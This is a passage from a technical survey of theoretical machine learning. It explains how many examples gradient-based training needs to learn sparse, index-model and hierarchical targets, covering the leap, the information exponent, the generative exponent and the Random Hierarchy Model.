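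The usual hardness bounds for SQ algorithms cannot establish this gap, because staircases are easy for such algorithms. They can test each input for a correlation with the label, then test the product of the input they found with each other input, and so on, using at most d queries per degree. *The merged-staircase property* therefore gives a separate lower bound for linear methods. If P grows slowly with d, no linear method learns the staircase from polynomially many examples, while the network's bound stays polynomial. However, P has to grow very slowly, because the paper's bound for the network is proportional to e^(e^P)·d, and e^(e^P) is already about 500 million for P = 3.

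*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) shows that the same property separates easy from hard targets for greedy regression trees, which don't use gradients. These trees repeatedly split the data on whichever single input reduces the error most. They need few examples for merged-staircase functions but exponentially many in d for the others. With the target z₁z₂z₃, no single split reduces the error, so the tree splits on irrelevant inputs and halves its remaining data each time. Networks and trees both build up a function in small steps, each of which has to improve the fit.

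### The leap

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extended the theory to functions without the merged-staircase property. It defines the *leap* of a function as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. In the table of examples above, each function's leap is the largest number in the middle column of its row. Merged-staircase functions have leap 1, and a product of k inputs has leap k.

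Their main conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size whose starting weights favour no direction, trained by one-pass SGD on the squared loss. It predicts that such a network learns a sparse function of leap L in about

$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors, and cannot do so in fewer. As with the earlier theorem, the conjecture allows for exceptional coefficients. Each step uses one new example, so the same formula gives the number of examples.

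The next table compares three targets of degree 6. The figures for d = 100 ignore constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Examples for linear methods | Predicted examples for SGD | SGD at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁⋯z₆ | 6 | d⁶ | d⁵ | 10 billion |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁⋯z₆ | 3 | d⁶ | d² | 10,000 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z₆ | 1 | d⁶ | d | 100 |

A network needs a million times less training to learn the product of six inputs when the term z₁z₂z₃ is added to the target, because it can find three of the inputs first.

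A rough calculation in the paper, for Gaussian inputs, explains the exponent L − 1. Suppose that the target is z₁⋯z_L with L > 2, and that a unit has the same weight α on all L relevant inputs. At the start, α is 1/√d. The average gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the product of the other L − 1, or α^(L−1). With a step size η, the weight therefore reaches a constant size after T steps only if ηT is about d^(L/2−1). Meanwhile, the noise in single-example gradients moves α randomly by about η√T, and this must not exceed the starting value. Together,

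$$\eta T\approx d^{L/2-1}\quad\text{and}\quad \eta\sqrt T\lesssim d^{-1/2}\quad\text{give}\quad T\gtrsim d^{L-1}.$$

A larger step size would speed up the growth, but the noise would then drown out the signal.

### How much of the conjecture is proved

Abbe and colleagues prove that correlational SQ algorithms, which use only correlations with the label, have complexity at least of order d^L for binary inputs and d^(L/2) for Gaussian inputs. Like other SQ bounds, these do not cover one-pass SGD.

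Their positive theorems are for Gaussian inputs and a network with one hidden layer, trained in two stages, hidden weights first. The hidden weights are projected after each step to stop them from growing too large. The targets are single products or sums of nested products, where each term contains all the inputs of the previous term and adds at least two more. For these, about d^(L−1) steps are enough for the hidden layer to find the relevant inputs. The proof that the network then fits the target covers only some of these functions, such as z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, and requires a suitable activation. For parities of k binary inputs, *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reports an upper bound for sign SGD that matches the statistical query lower bound. Sign SGD is a variant that uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

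The leap measures how hard a function is to learn with one way of training, not how much information the data contains. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about d^(L/2) examples are enough for L ≥ 2 if training reuses them. They also cite a 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka that learns low-dimensional polynomials of Gaussian inputs from about d examples, regardless of the leap.

### Plateaus during training

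If the network finds its inputs in groups, the error should stay flat while training searches for the next group and drop once it succeeds. Abbe and colleagues observed this pattern with 100 binary inputs and the target

$$z_1+z_1\cdots z_5+z_1\cdots z_9+z_1\cdots z_{14}.$$

The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new inputs. A network with 300 hidden units learned z₁ after roughly d steps, the products of five and nine inputs after about d³ steps, and the product of fourteen after about d⁴. This run trained both layers together with a constant step size, so the plateaus appear even without the modifications used in the proof. Five-layer networks trained on z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁⋯z₆ also showed plateaus, which became more pronounced as d increased from 50 to 400.

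The order of events is better established than the exponents, because a run at a single value of d cannot distinguish a power of d from a constant factor. In the 2022 simulations, also with d = 100, SGD needed about d² examples to leave the plateau for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and about d^2.7 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. These functions have leaps 2 and 3, so the later conjecture predicts d and d² examples, respectively. The results fit the conjecture only if constants and logarithms contribute factors of about 100 and 25.

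Training methods other than SGD can produce similar delays. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports a run in which a two-hidden-layer ReLU network was trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. Each of the 32 tasks combined one input specific to that task with a parity of three inputs that eight tasks shared. In the task the paper highlights, the network learned the single-input part by step 750 and the parity only by step 12,550.

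### When the number of relevant inputs grows

The leap describes how much training is needed to find the relevant inputs. For fixed P, the training needed to fit the function afterwards does not depend on d, so the conjecture need not include it. It may still matter in practice. On Gaussian inputs with d = 50, a two-layer network soon found the inputs of z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ but had difficulty fitting the terms, while a five-layer network fitted them better and faster.

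When P grows with d, a small leap is no longer good evidence that training will succeed. For example, Abbe and colleagues add z₁ + 2z₂ + … + Pz_P to a parity of many of the same inputs. The resulting function has leap 1 because the single-input terms reveal every relevant input, but the network still has to fit a large parity of those inputs, which may be hard.

Deeper networks can sometimes build such large products in stages. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study *hierarchical staircase functions*, which can depend on all d inputs. Each new term must be a product of a bounded number of single inputs or terms from earlier levels. With eight inputs, one such function is a weighted sum of these three levels:

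- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂⋯x₈

The degree doubles at each level, so log₂ d levels are enough to reach the parity of all d inputs. Ren and colleagues prove that a network with about as many layers as the function has levels can learn it with polynomial size, data and time if the number of terms is polynomial and no coefficient is too small. Each layer forms products of the features found so far and keeps those that correlate with the label. The theorem covers layerwise coordinate descent on a network designed for this purpose, so it does not show that ordinary SGD would succeed.

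They also prove that networks of constant depth and polynomial width cannot even approximate the functions in this doubling family, which is a limit on expressiveness. This result assumes smooth activations, such as tanh, and weights of limited size. It does not contradict the existence of a small one-hidden-layer network that computes parity exactly, because that network uses ReLU units and large weights.

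### Inputs that come in correlated groups

The leap theory assumes independent inputs, but in real data many features, such as neighbouring pixels or genes that are active together, carry overlapping information. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) proves that without such structure, parities of hidden features remain hard for SQ algorithms.

Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, study a model in which the structure is in the inputs. It has N independent hidden bits s₁, …, s_N, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and it divides the d observed features into N clusters C₁, …, C_N. Every feature in a cluster is a noisy measurement of the same hidden bit, and the label can be any function of the hidden bits:

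$$x_j=s_i\,\xi_j\ \text{ for } j\in C_i,\qquad y=f(s).$$

The noise variables ξⱼ are independent, with means mⱼ and no heavy tails. In the simplest case, each feature is its hidden bit, flipped with probability δ, so mⱼ = 1 − 2δ. The number of hidden bits stays fixed as d grows.

The signal of a cluster is the sum of mⱼ² over its features. Two assumptions ensure that the features reveal the hidden bits: the total signal grows in proportion to d, and no cluster has a vanishing share of it. With flipped copies, both hold if the clusters have comparable sizes and δ stays away from ½.

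Under these assumptions, a network with one hidden layer learns any f from a number of examples that grows only as (log d)². Training consists of one gradient step on the hidden layer, using a batch of that size, followed by SGD on the output weights with fresh batches. The theorem covers test error, so it concerns generalisation as well as optimisation.

The conjecture predicts that learning a product of three independent inputs, which has leap 3, takes about d² examples, or a million for d = 1000. The corresponding figure for the label s₁s₂s₃ in the cluster model is (log d)², or about 48. Both figures omit constants, and those in the cluster theorem grow exponentially with N.

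The gap comes from the size of the first gradient. For z₁z₂z₃ with independent inputs, the average gradient for the first weight is proportional to the product of the other two weights. Each is about 1/√d at the start, so the gradient is of order 1/d. In the cluster model, a hidden unit with weights wⱼ responds to the bit sᵢ through the combined weight

$$\Delta_i=\sum_{j\in C_i}m_j w_j.$$

This sum includes a constant share of all d features. Its typical size is the square root of the cluster's signal divided by d, which does not shrink as d grows. The first gradient for a feature in cluster 1 is proportional to Δ₂Δ₃ to leading order, so it has a constant size, and a small batch is enough to estimate it.

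After this one step, each hidden unit computes approximately a weighted sum of the hidden bits. Because the starting weights are random, this sum very likely differs between any two combinations of bits with different labels. The output layer can then fit f from these sums, but the proof needs a width proportional to 2^N and a polynomial activation of degree at least 2^N.

The conjecture about the leap applies only to independent inputs, so this does not contradict it. But it means that when the inputs contain many copies of each hidden variable, a large leap in those variables is not evidence that the target is hard.

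The advantage shrinks as the copies become noisier. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove a second theorem for flipped copies in equal clusters, using ReLU units. It holds for 1 − 2δ as small as about (log d)²/√d, but excludes some targets. The size of the first batch grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2δ)², and when 1 − 2δ is that small, the total number of examples is roughly proportional to d.

Experiments tested the prediction with standard SGD on both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units. The label was the parity of three hidden bits, and each feature flipped with probability 0.2. Once d was large enough, the number of examples needed for a test loss below 0.05 hardly changed as d grew. At d = 300, the number needed rose as the flip probability approached ½, which matches the theory.

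The researchers also trained a network on real data, to distinguish three types of blood cell by the activity of their genes, which form correlated blocks. The accuracy curves for 200 or more genes were nearly the same. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because the three types were already well separated and the task may not involve anything like a parity. The researchers also added genes in order of variability, so the later ones may have added little information.

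Photographs fit the model less well than gene activity does. In the model, each feature belongs permanently to one cluster, but an object in a photograph can appear at different positions and so affect different pixels. The network would also have to be very wide. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 50 independent dimensions. If each dimension corresponded to one hidden bit, the construction in the proof would need about 10¹⁵ hidden units.

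## Functions of a few directions in Gaussian data

The leap applies to targets that depend on a few input coordinates. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, no coordinate is special, because the distribution looks the same after any rotation. The natural counterpart is a target that depends on a few directions. A *single-index model* depends on one:

$$y=g(z),\qquad z=w^\star\cdot x,$$

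where w\* is a hidden vector of length 1 and g is the *link function*. Some versions add noise to the label. A *multi-index model* depends on r projections z₁, …, z_r, with r fixed as d grows. Small ReLU networks and polynomials in a few variables are examples.

The main difficulty is finding the hidden directions. Once a learner has them, it only needs to fit a function of r variables, and the resources this requires do not depend on d.

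### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian inputs what Fourier–Walsh terms do for bits. The first four are

$$h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\quad h_4=\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}.$$

Any link function g with finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials hₖ. The weight on hₖ is cₖ = 𝔼[g(z)hₖ(z)], because different Hermite polynomials of the same Gaussian variable z are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. The *information exponent* is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which cₖ is not zero.

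Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced this exponent to analyse one-pass SGD. For single-index models, they train one unit g(w·x) that already has the correct link function, and keep w at length 1. The average squared loss then depends only on the overlap m = w·w\*:

$$L(m)=2\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2\,(1-m^k)+\text{constant}.$$

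A random starting vector in d dimensions has an overlap m of about 1/√d with the target direction, or 0.03 for d = 1000. When m is small, the lowest power of m in the loss dominates, so the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1), where k is the information exponent. If k = 1, the slope is constant and training makes progress immediately, but if k = 3, the slope is proportional to m², which is about 0.001 at the start for d = 1000.

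Single-example gradients also contain noise, which limits the step size. The same balance between signal and noise as in the leap calculation gives the following requirements.

| Information exponent | Link functions | Examples for one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | d |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | d log d |
| k ≥ 3 | hₖ | d^(k−1) |

Ben Arous and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that differ by at most a factor of order (log d)². The upper bounds assume that the overlap starts positive. For k ≥ 3, the lower bound assumes a step size small enough to control the noise. For any bounded step size, they prove only a weaker lower bound of d^(k/2).

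Small changes to the link function can change the exponent. The functions z and z³ have exponent 1, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3. In simulations with d = 3000, runs on z³ − 3z from random starts used almost all of their 90 million examples to reach a substantial overlap. When training started at an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough. The theorem predicts this contrast, since training needs only about d more examples after it leaves the region near zero overlap.

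These bounds depend on the unit's activation having the same Hermite coefficients as the link function. If the coefficients differ, the product of the two kth coefficients replaces cₖ² in the loss. In one of the paper's examples, the second-order product is positive and the fourth-order product is equally large but negative. The overlap then stops at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, however long training continues.

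### Transforming the label

The label y = z³ − 3z has no correlation with z, but a learner can still find the direction using only extreme labels. The function z³ − 3z has a local maximum of 2 at z = −1 and next reaches 2 at z = 2, so a label above 2 implies z > 2. By symmetry, a label below −2 implies z < −2. Replacing each label with +1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise therefore gives a new label that is correlated with z.

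For d = 1000, averaging the inputs weighted by the new labels finds the direction w\* from a few thousand examples. Out of 3,900 examples, about 178 have a nonzero new label. Their weighted average has a component of about 2.37 along w\* and a random component of length √(1000/178) ≈ 2.37 in the other directions, so its overlap with w\* is about 0.71. Reaching an overlap of 0.95 takes about 36,000 examples.

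The next table compares this with other approaches to the same link function. It omits constants and logarithms.

| Approach | Examples | At d = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-invariant kernel methods | d³ | 1 billion |
| One-pass SGD on the squared loss | d² | 1 million |
| Lower bound for correlational SQ algorithms | d^1.5 | 32,000 |
| Algorithms that may transform the label | d | 1,000 |

Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the *generative exponent* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation T of the label can produce:

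$$k^\star=\min_T\,\mathrm{IE}(T\circ g).$$

Here IE is the information exponent. Equivalently, k\* is the smallest k for which the average of hₖ(z) among examples with the same label is nonzero for at least one label. If g is a polynomial, its generative exponent is 2 when g is even and 1 otherwise. An even g cannot have generative exponent 1 because z and −z always produce the same label. The third Hermite polynomial is not even, so its generative exponent is 1, although its information exponent is 3.

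Generative exponents above 2 require exact cancellations. For example, g(z) = z²exp(−z²) has exponent 4. Each label y between 0 and the maximum comes from two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above. Weighted by how often they occur, these values contribute −1/(2√y) and +1/(2√y) to the average of z² − 1, up to a common factor, so they cancel for every label. With the link function z²exp(−1.1z²) instead, the highest labels come from z² ≈ 0.91, so the average of z² − 1 for those labels is about −0.09, and the exponent falls to 2.

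### Upper and lower bounds

Damian and colleagues prove that about

$$d^{\max(1,\,k^\star/2)}$$

examples are enough for an efficient algorithm. It first applies the best transformation to the labels. For k\* = 2, it then averages T(y)(xxᵀ − I) over the examples. This average is close to a multiple of w\*w\*ᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is close to w\* or −w\*. For larger exponents, the algorithm starts from a Hermite polynomial of x with k\* indices, and sums over pairs of indices until only a vector or a matrix remains.

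The lower bounds have the same exponent but cover restricted classes of algorithms. An SQ algorithm with polynomially many queries needs a precision that corresponds to about d^(k\*/2) examples under a standard heuristic based on sampling error.

The second lower bound concerns tests that compute a polynomial of the data. With far fewer than d^(k\*/2) examples, no polynomial of degree around (log d)² can distinguish the real data from data in which labels are independent of inputs. If the *low-degree conjecture* holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish them either.

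With unlimited computing time, about d examples are enough for any link function, because the learner can compare all candidate directions. For k\* = 4 and d = 1000, exhaustive search needs roughly 1,000 examples, while the efficient algorithm needs roughly a million.

The low-degree conjecture applies only to problems that tolerate some noise. Without label noise, algorithms based on lattice reduction can find the hidden direction for certain periodic link functions from fewer examples than the SQ bound requires. These algorithms use exact algebraic structure, as Gaussian elimination does for parity.

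### Several directions and the generative leap

With several hidden directions, a learner can use the ones it has found to look for the rest. In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) let the transformation depend on both the label and the projections onto directions already found. At each stage, they take the smallest order k at which some transformation reveals a new direction. The *generative leap* is the largest k over all stages.

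They prove that recovering all the directions efficiently takes about d^(k\*/2) examples, or d if k\* is below 2, where k\* is now the generative leap. The upper bound comes from a spectral algorithm that does not need to know the link function. The lower bound is for low-degree polynomials, and other researchers have proved SQ lower bounds of the same order.

| Target | Generative leap | Examples |
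|---|---|---|
| sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r), r ≥ 2 | r | d^(r/2) |
| polynomials in z₁, …, z_r | at most 2 | d |
| +1 inside an intersection of half-spaces, −1 outside | at most 2 | d |
| ReLU networks of any fixed depth on z₁, …, z_r | at most 2 | d |

Taking the sign of a product makes it harder to learn. The square of z₁z₂z₃ is correlated with z₁² − 1, so squaring the label reveals the directions from about d examples. Squaring sign(z₁z₂z₃) doesn't help, because the result is always 1. No other transformation helps either, because transforming a label with only two possible values just shifts and rescales it. For the same reason, transforming the label doesn't make parity on binary inputs any easier to learn.

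For any non-constant link function, almost every linear transformation of z₁, …, z_r gives a target with a generative leap of at most 2. The sign of a product has a large generative leap when its directions are exactly perpendicular, but therefore almost never when they are chosen at random.

The theorem does not limit how the constant depends on r. In one example from the paper, the label is the sum of the squares of the first r − 1 projections plus the sign of the product of all r. The squares determine the space spanned by the first r − 1 directions, but not the individual directions. Damian, Lee and Bruna conjecture that learning this target takes at least d·exp(r) examples, even though the target's exponent is small.

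### How reusing examples transforms the label

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) showed that two steps of gradient descent on the squared loss, taken on the same examples, can apply a nonlinear function to the label y. A single step cannot, because the gradient contains y only as a factor.

Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate the effect with one hidden unit σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. Leaving out the network's own output, the first step on an example (x, y) with step size η gives

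$$w^1=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x.$$

The second step on the same example adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'(w^1\cdot x)\,x=\eta\,y\,\sigma'\!\big(\eta\,\sigma'(0)\|x\|^2\,y\big)\,x.$$

Since ‖x‖² is close to d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of σ′ a constant multiple of the label, cy. Expanding the factor in front of x gives

$$y\,\sigma'(cy)\approx\sigma'(0)\,y+c\,\sigma''(0)\,y^2+\tfrac12c^2\sigma'''(0)\,y^3.$$

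For y = z³ − 3z, neither y nor y² is correlated with z, but 𝔼[y³z] = 324. The second step therefore moves the weights towards or away from w\*, unless σ‴(0) is zero.

Using a fresh example (x′, y′) in the second step would not have this effect. The product x·x′ multiplies the old label y instead of y′, and it is only about √d in size, whereas ‖x‖² is about d. The new label y′ would still enter the gradient only as a factor.

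Dandi and colleagues call the effect of the first step "hidden progress". After this step, the unit's output on each training example depends on that example's label, even though the weights have not yet gained any overlap with w\*. They prove that two steps on the same batch of order d examples are enough for the weights to gain a constant overlap with every direction that correlates with some polynomial transformation of the label. The theorem covers two-layer networks with fixed output weights and a suitable smooth activation.

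They also ran simulations with one ReLU unit, d = 5000 and batches of 15,000 examples. On the third Hermite polynomial, training on a single repeated batch found the direction in two steps, while training on a fresh batch at each step learned nothing. On the fourth, which is even, neither method found the direction. For even targets, no fixed number of steps on order d examples is enough, because the gradient points toward w\* rather than −w\* only if the weights are already closer to w\*.

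Lee and colleagues handle even polynomials by training for longer. They prove that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial single-index model to vanishing test error with a number of examples and steps proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem covers both optimisation and generalisation. For a general link function with generative exponent k\*, their result requires about d^max(k\*−1, 1) examples, which is more than the best algorithm needs when k\* is above 2.

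The training procedure in the proof is artificial. It draws a new batch after every two steps, trains the hidden layer before the output layer, and averages successive weights to stabilise training. For polynomial targets, each hidden unit has its own random polynomial activation, and the constants grow exponentially with the target's degree. But Lee and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the third Hermite polynomial. Repeated steps on one batch achieved low test error with roughly d examples, whereas one-pass SGD did not find the direction even with order d² examples.

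Other work suggests that the advantage does not depend on these procedures. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) analyses SGD that processes each example twice in a row, and reports a similar effect when training makes several ordinary passes over the data. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) also finds that the full-batch method needs fewer examples. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) study noisy gradient descent that uses all n examples at every step. With a matching link function, the network's generalisation error on single-index models in the long-time limit is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This result does not cover how many steps training takes.

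### Which costs are necessary

Dandi and colleagues showed that training with reused data can learn many targets with a large leap from order d examples. This disproved the conjecture that such training needs about d^(L/2) examples for a target of leap L. The information exponent had seemed to determine how many examples gradient descent needs, because theorems gave matching bounds for one-pass SGD and the lower bound for correlational SQ algorithms seemed to cover other gradient methods that use the squared loss.

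The original theorems are still correct, but the d^(k−1) sample requirement is specific to one pass over fresh examples with the squared loss. Changing the loss or how the data are used can remove it. Similarly, the merged-staircase property is necessary only for learning with SGD from order d fresh examples.

One-pass theory may also be a poor model of training on real data. Dandi and colleagues point out that real data sets contain many similar examples, so they expect even a single pass to behave like training with repetition.

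The generative exponent is a better candidate for a necessary condition because its lower bounds cover many more algorithms, but it excludes few targets. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, note that, apart from parity-like problems, targets with exponents above 2 are usually finely tuned and become easier to learn after a small perturbation. Almost all other single-index models are learnable from on the order of d examples.

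The constant in front of d can still be large when labels are noisy. Defilippis and colleagues study even link functions with labels

$$y=\sqrt\lambda\,g(z)+\xi,$$

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise and λ is small. Their *noise sensitivity exponent* β is the smallest power for which g(z)^β is correlated with z² − 1. Exhaustive search needs at most order d/λ examples, while the best algorithm in a broad class of iterative methods needs order d/λ^β.

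For z², β is 1 and there is no gap in the power of λ. For the fourth Hermite polynomial, β is 2, so the learner has to square the label. Squaring shrinks the signal from √λ to λ but leaves the noise at a constant size. At λ = 0.01, this is the difference between needing about 100d examples and about 10,000d, ignoring constants. A target can therefore have a low generative exponent and still be hard to learn from noisy data.

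### Inputs that are not isotropic Gaussians

The Gaussian inputs in these theorems are *isotropic*, meaning that they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations. They therefore have no clusters, smooth regions or recurring local patterns. Unlabelled inputs contain no information about w\*, so the learner can find it only by using the labels. In natural data, the inputs alone may reveal which directions matter, as in the cluster model, where correlated copies of each hidden bit remove the difficulty of a large leap.

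*Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) allows Gaussian inputs to be correlated and have unequal variances. It proves upper and lower bounds for a single neuron trained with ordinary SGD, with d replaced by an effective dimension that depends on the covariance matrix. Training adapts to the covariance without a separate step to estimate it. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the effective dimension should be much smaller than d.

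Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, keep the rotational symmetry of Gaussian data but let the length of the input vector follow any distribution. They replace Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, their counterparts on the sphere. One of their two families of methods uses the fewest examples, and the other, based on one-pass SGD, runs fastest. They argue that, in general, there may be no single method that achieves both.

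Other results show that non-Gaussian inputs can lead to the same training behaviour. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) shows that when the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, SGD has the same large-d limit as for Gaussian inputs, although some of the random fluctuations around that limit differ. *Long-time dynamics and universality of nonconvex gradient descent* (2025) shows that, with many more examples than dimensions, gradient descent on single-index models stays close to a path described by two equations for two numbers.

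This agreement is plausible when w\* is spread over many coordinates, because the central limit theorem then makes w\*·x approximately Gaussian. It fails if w\* selects a single binary input, because the projection then takes only two values. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are not independent, and rotating the vector of pixel values does not give an equally likely photograph. Damian, Lee and Bruna leave extending the generative leap to more complicated input distributions for future work.

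## Data generated by layers of rules

The leap and the generative exponent describe labels that depend on a few inputs or directions. A network with one hidden layer can learn such labels, so these theories do little to explain why deeper networks help. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied data whose labels depend on every input through several levels of structure. Their *Random Hierarchy Model* resembles the generated images of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz. Both follow Mossel's *Deep learning and hierarchal generative models* (2016), which introduced such problems to show how much learning depends on correlations between inputs and labels.

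### The model

The Random Hierarchy Model generates a string of symbols by starting from one of C equally likely class labels and applying L levels of rules. Each rule replaces one symbol with an ordered group of s symbols from the next level down. Every symbol has m rules, all equally likely. After L levels, the string has d = s^L symbols. The learner is given this string and its label, but not the rules or the intermediate symbols.

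Cagnetta and colleagues call the m groups that one symbol can produce *synonyms*, because swapping one for another never changes the label. The rules are unambiguous, meaning that no two symbols produce the same group, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the string to the label. With v symbols per level, the rules use mv of the v^s possible groups. Groups are assigned to symbols at random once, and the resulting rules generate all the training and test data.

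A small example has L = 2, s = 2 and m = 2, with hidden symbols a, b and c and visible symbols 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the random draw gives these rules:

| Symbol | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| class 1 | ab, ba |
| class 2 | ac, cb |
| a | 01, 20 |
| b | 11, 02 |
| c | 00, 21 |

To generate a string of class 1, we might choose ba, then expand b into 02 and a into 20, which gives 0220. Replacing 02 with its synonym 11 gives 1120, which is also in class 1. Each class contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings.

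The number of strings grows very quickly with depth. Each class contains m^((d−1)/(s−1)) strings. With eight classes, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 4, each string has 16 symbols and there are 8¹⁶ strings in total, or about 3 × 10¹⁴.

Several familiar explanations for learnability do not apply to this model. For some parameters the model generates every possible string, so the inputs have no low-dimensional structure. Changing a single symbol can change the label, so the target is not smooth. The label depends on all d symbols, not just a few.

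### Finding synonyms by counting

In the example, a learner can discover the hidden symbols by counting how often each first pair occurs in each class:

| First pair | Share of strings in class 1 |
|---|---|
| 01 or 20 | 50% |
| 11 or 02 | 100% |
| 00 or 21 | 0% |

Synonyms have the same share because the label affects the first pair only through the hidden symbol above it. The learner can therefore group pairs with equal shares and name each group. This turns 0220 into ba. Only four pairs of hidden symbols occur, and each belongs to one class, so a second round of counting gives the label. Each round shortens the string by a factor of s.

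Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues show it for a network with one hidden layer that sees only the first *patch*, meaning the first s symbols, and has a separate input for every possible patch. The output weights are random and fixed, and all the hidden weights start at 1. After one gradient step on n examples, the response of hidden unit h to patch μ has changed in proportion to

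$$\sum_{\alpha=1}^{C}a_{h,\alpha}\left(\frac{N(\mu,\alpha)}{n}-\frac{N(\mu)}{C\,n}\right).$$

Here a_{h,α} is the unit's output weight for class α, N(μ) is the number of training examples that start with μ, and N(μ, α) is the number of those in class α. With enough data, synonyms have nearly equal counts, so the unit responds to them in nearly the same way.

### Why the number of examples grows as m^L

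In larger models, the class shares of different patches are much closer than in the example, and the learner needs enough data to tell them apart. Cagnetta and colleagues compare these differences with the sampling error.

For a given class, L successive choices among m rules determine the first patch, so there are m^L sequences of choices. They lead to mv possible patches, which means that each patch results from m^L/(mv) sequences on average. The actual number varies between patches because the rules are random. If the sequences behave like independent draws, the relative size of this variation is

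$$\text{signal}\approx\left(\frac{m^L}{mv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

A training set of n examples contains about n/(Cmv) examples for each combination of class and first patch. The relative error of each count is therefore

$$\text{noise}\approx\left(\frac{n}{Cmv}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than

$$n^\star\approx C\,m^L.$$

A longer calculation in the paper, without the independence assumption, gives the same result for large m and C.

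With m = v = C = 8 and L = 4, for instance, 4,096 sequences lead to 64 patches, so each patch results from about 64 sequences, give or take 8. A class's share of the strings that start with a given patch is 12.5% on average and typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points. To detect this variation, the learner needs about 64 examples for each of the 512 combinations of class and patch, or 32,768 in total, which is about one in nine billion of the possible strings.

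The lowest level is the hardest to learn because it is furthest from the label. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) describes the number of examples needed as growing by a factor of m for every unresolved rule between a patch and the label. Once a network has grouped the lowest patches, learning the next level requires only about Cm^(L−1) examples because that level is one rule closer to the label.

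The estimated number of examples for deep networks, m^L, is polynomial in the string length d, because m^L = d^(ln m/ln s). With m = 8 and s = 2, it is d³. For shallow networks, the conjectured number is m^(s^L), which is exponential in d. At m = 8, s = 2 and L = 4, the deep estimate is 8⁴ = 4,096 examples and the shallow one is 8¹⁶, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Both figures omit constant factors, including the number of classes in the deep estimate.

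### What trained networks do

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the deep estimate on ReLU convolutional networks with L hidden layers, whose filters each covered exactly one group of s symbols. They trained all layers together with SGD and counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. In experiments with s = 2, the number of examples required closely followed Cm^L and did not depend separately on v.

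The next table applies the fitted or predicted formulas for several learners to m = v = C = 8, s = 2 and L = 4. The figures are extrapolations and hold only up to constant factors.

| Learner | Examples | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering after each layer's gradient step | √C · m^L | 12,000 |
| Deep convolutional network | C · m^L | 33,000 |
| Deep fully connected network | C · m^L · s^L | 520,000 |
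| Two-layer fully connected network | m^(s^L) | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

A fully connected network has no built-in information about which symbols form a group, so it needs more examples by a factor of s^L. This factor equals d, so the total is still polynomial. Clustering needs fewer examples because it compares all the class shares of two patches together instead of one at a time. Whether ordinary training of all layers can work with as few examples is an open question.

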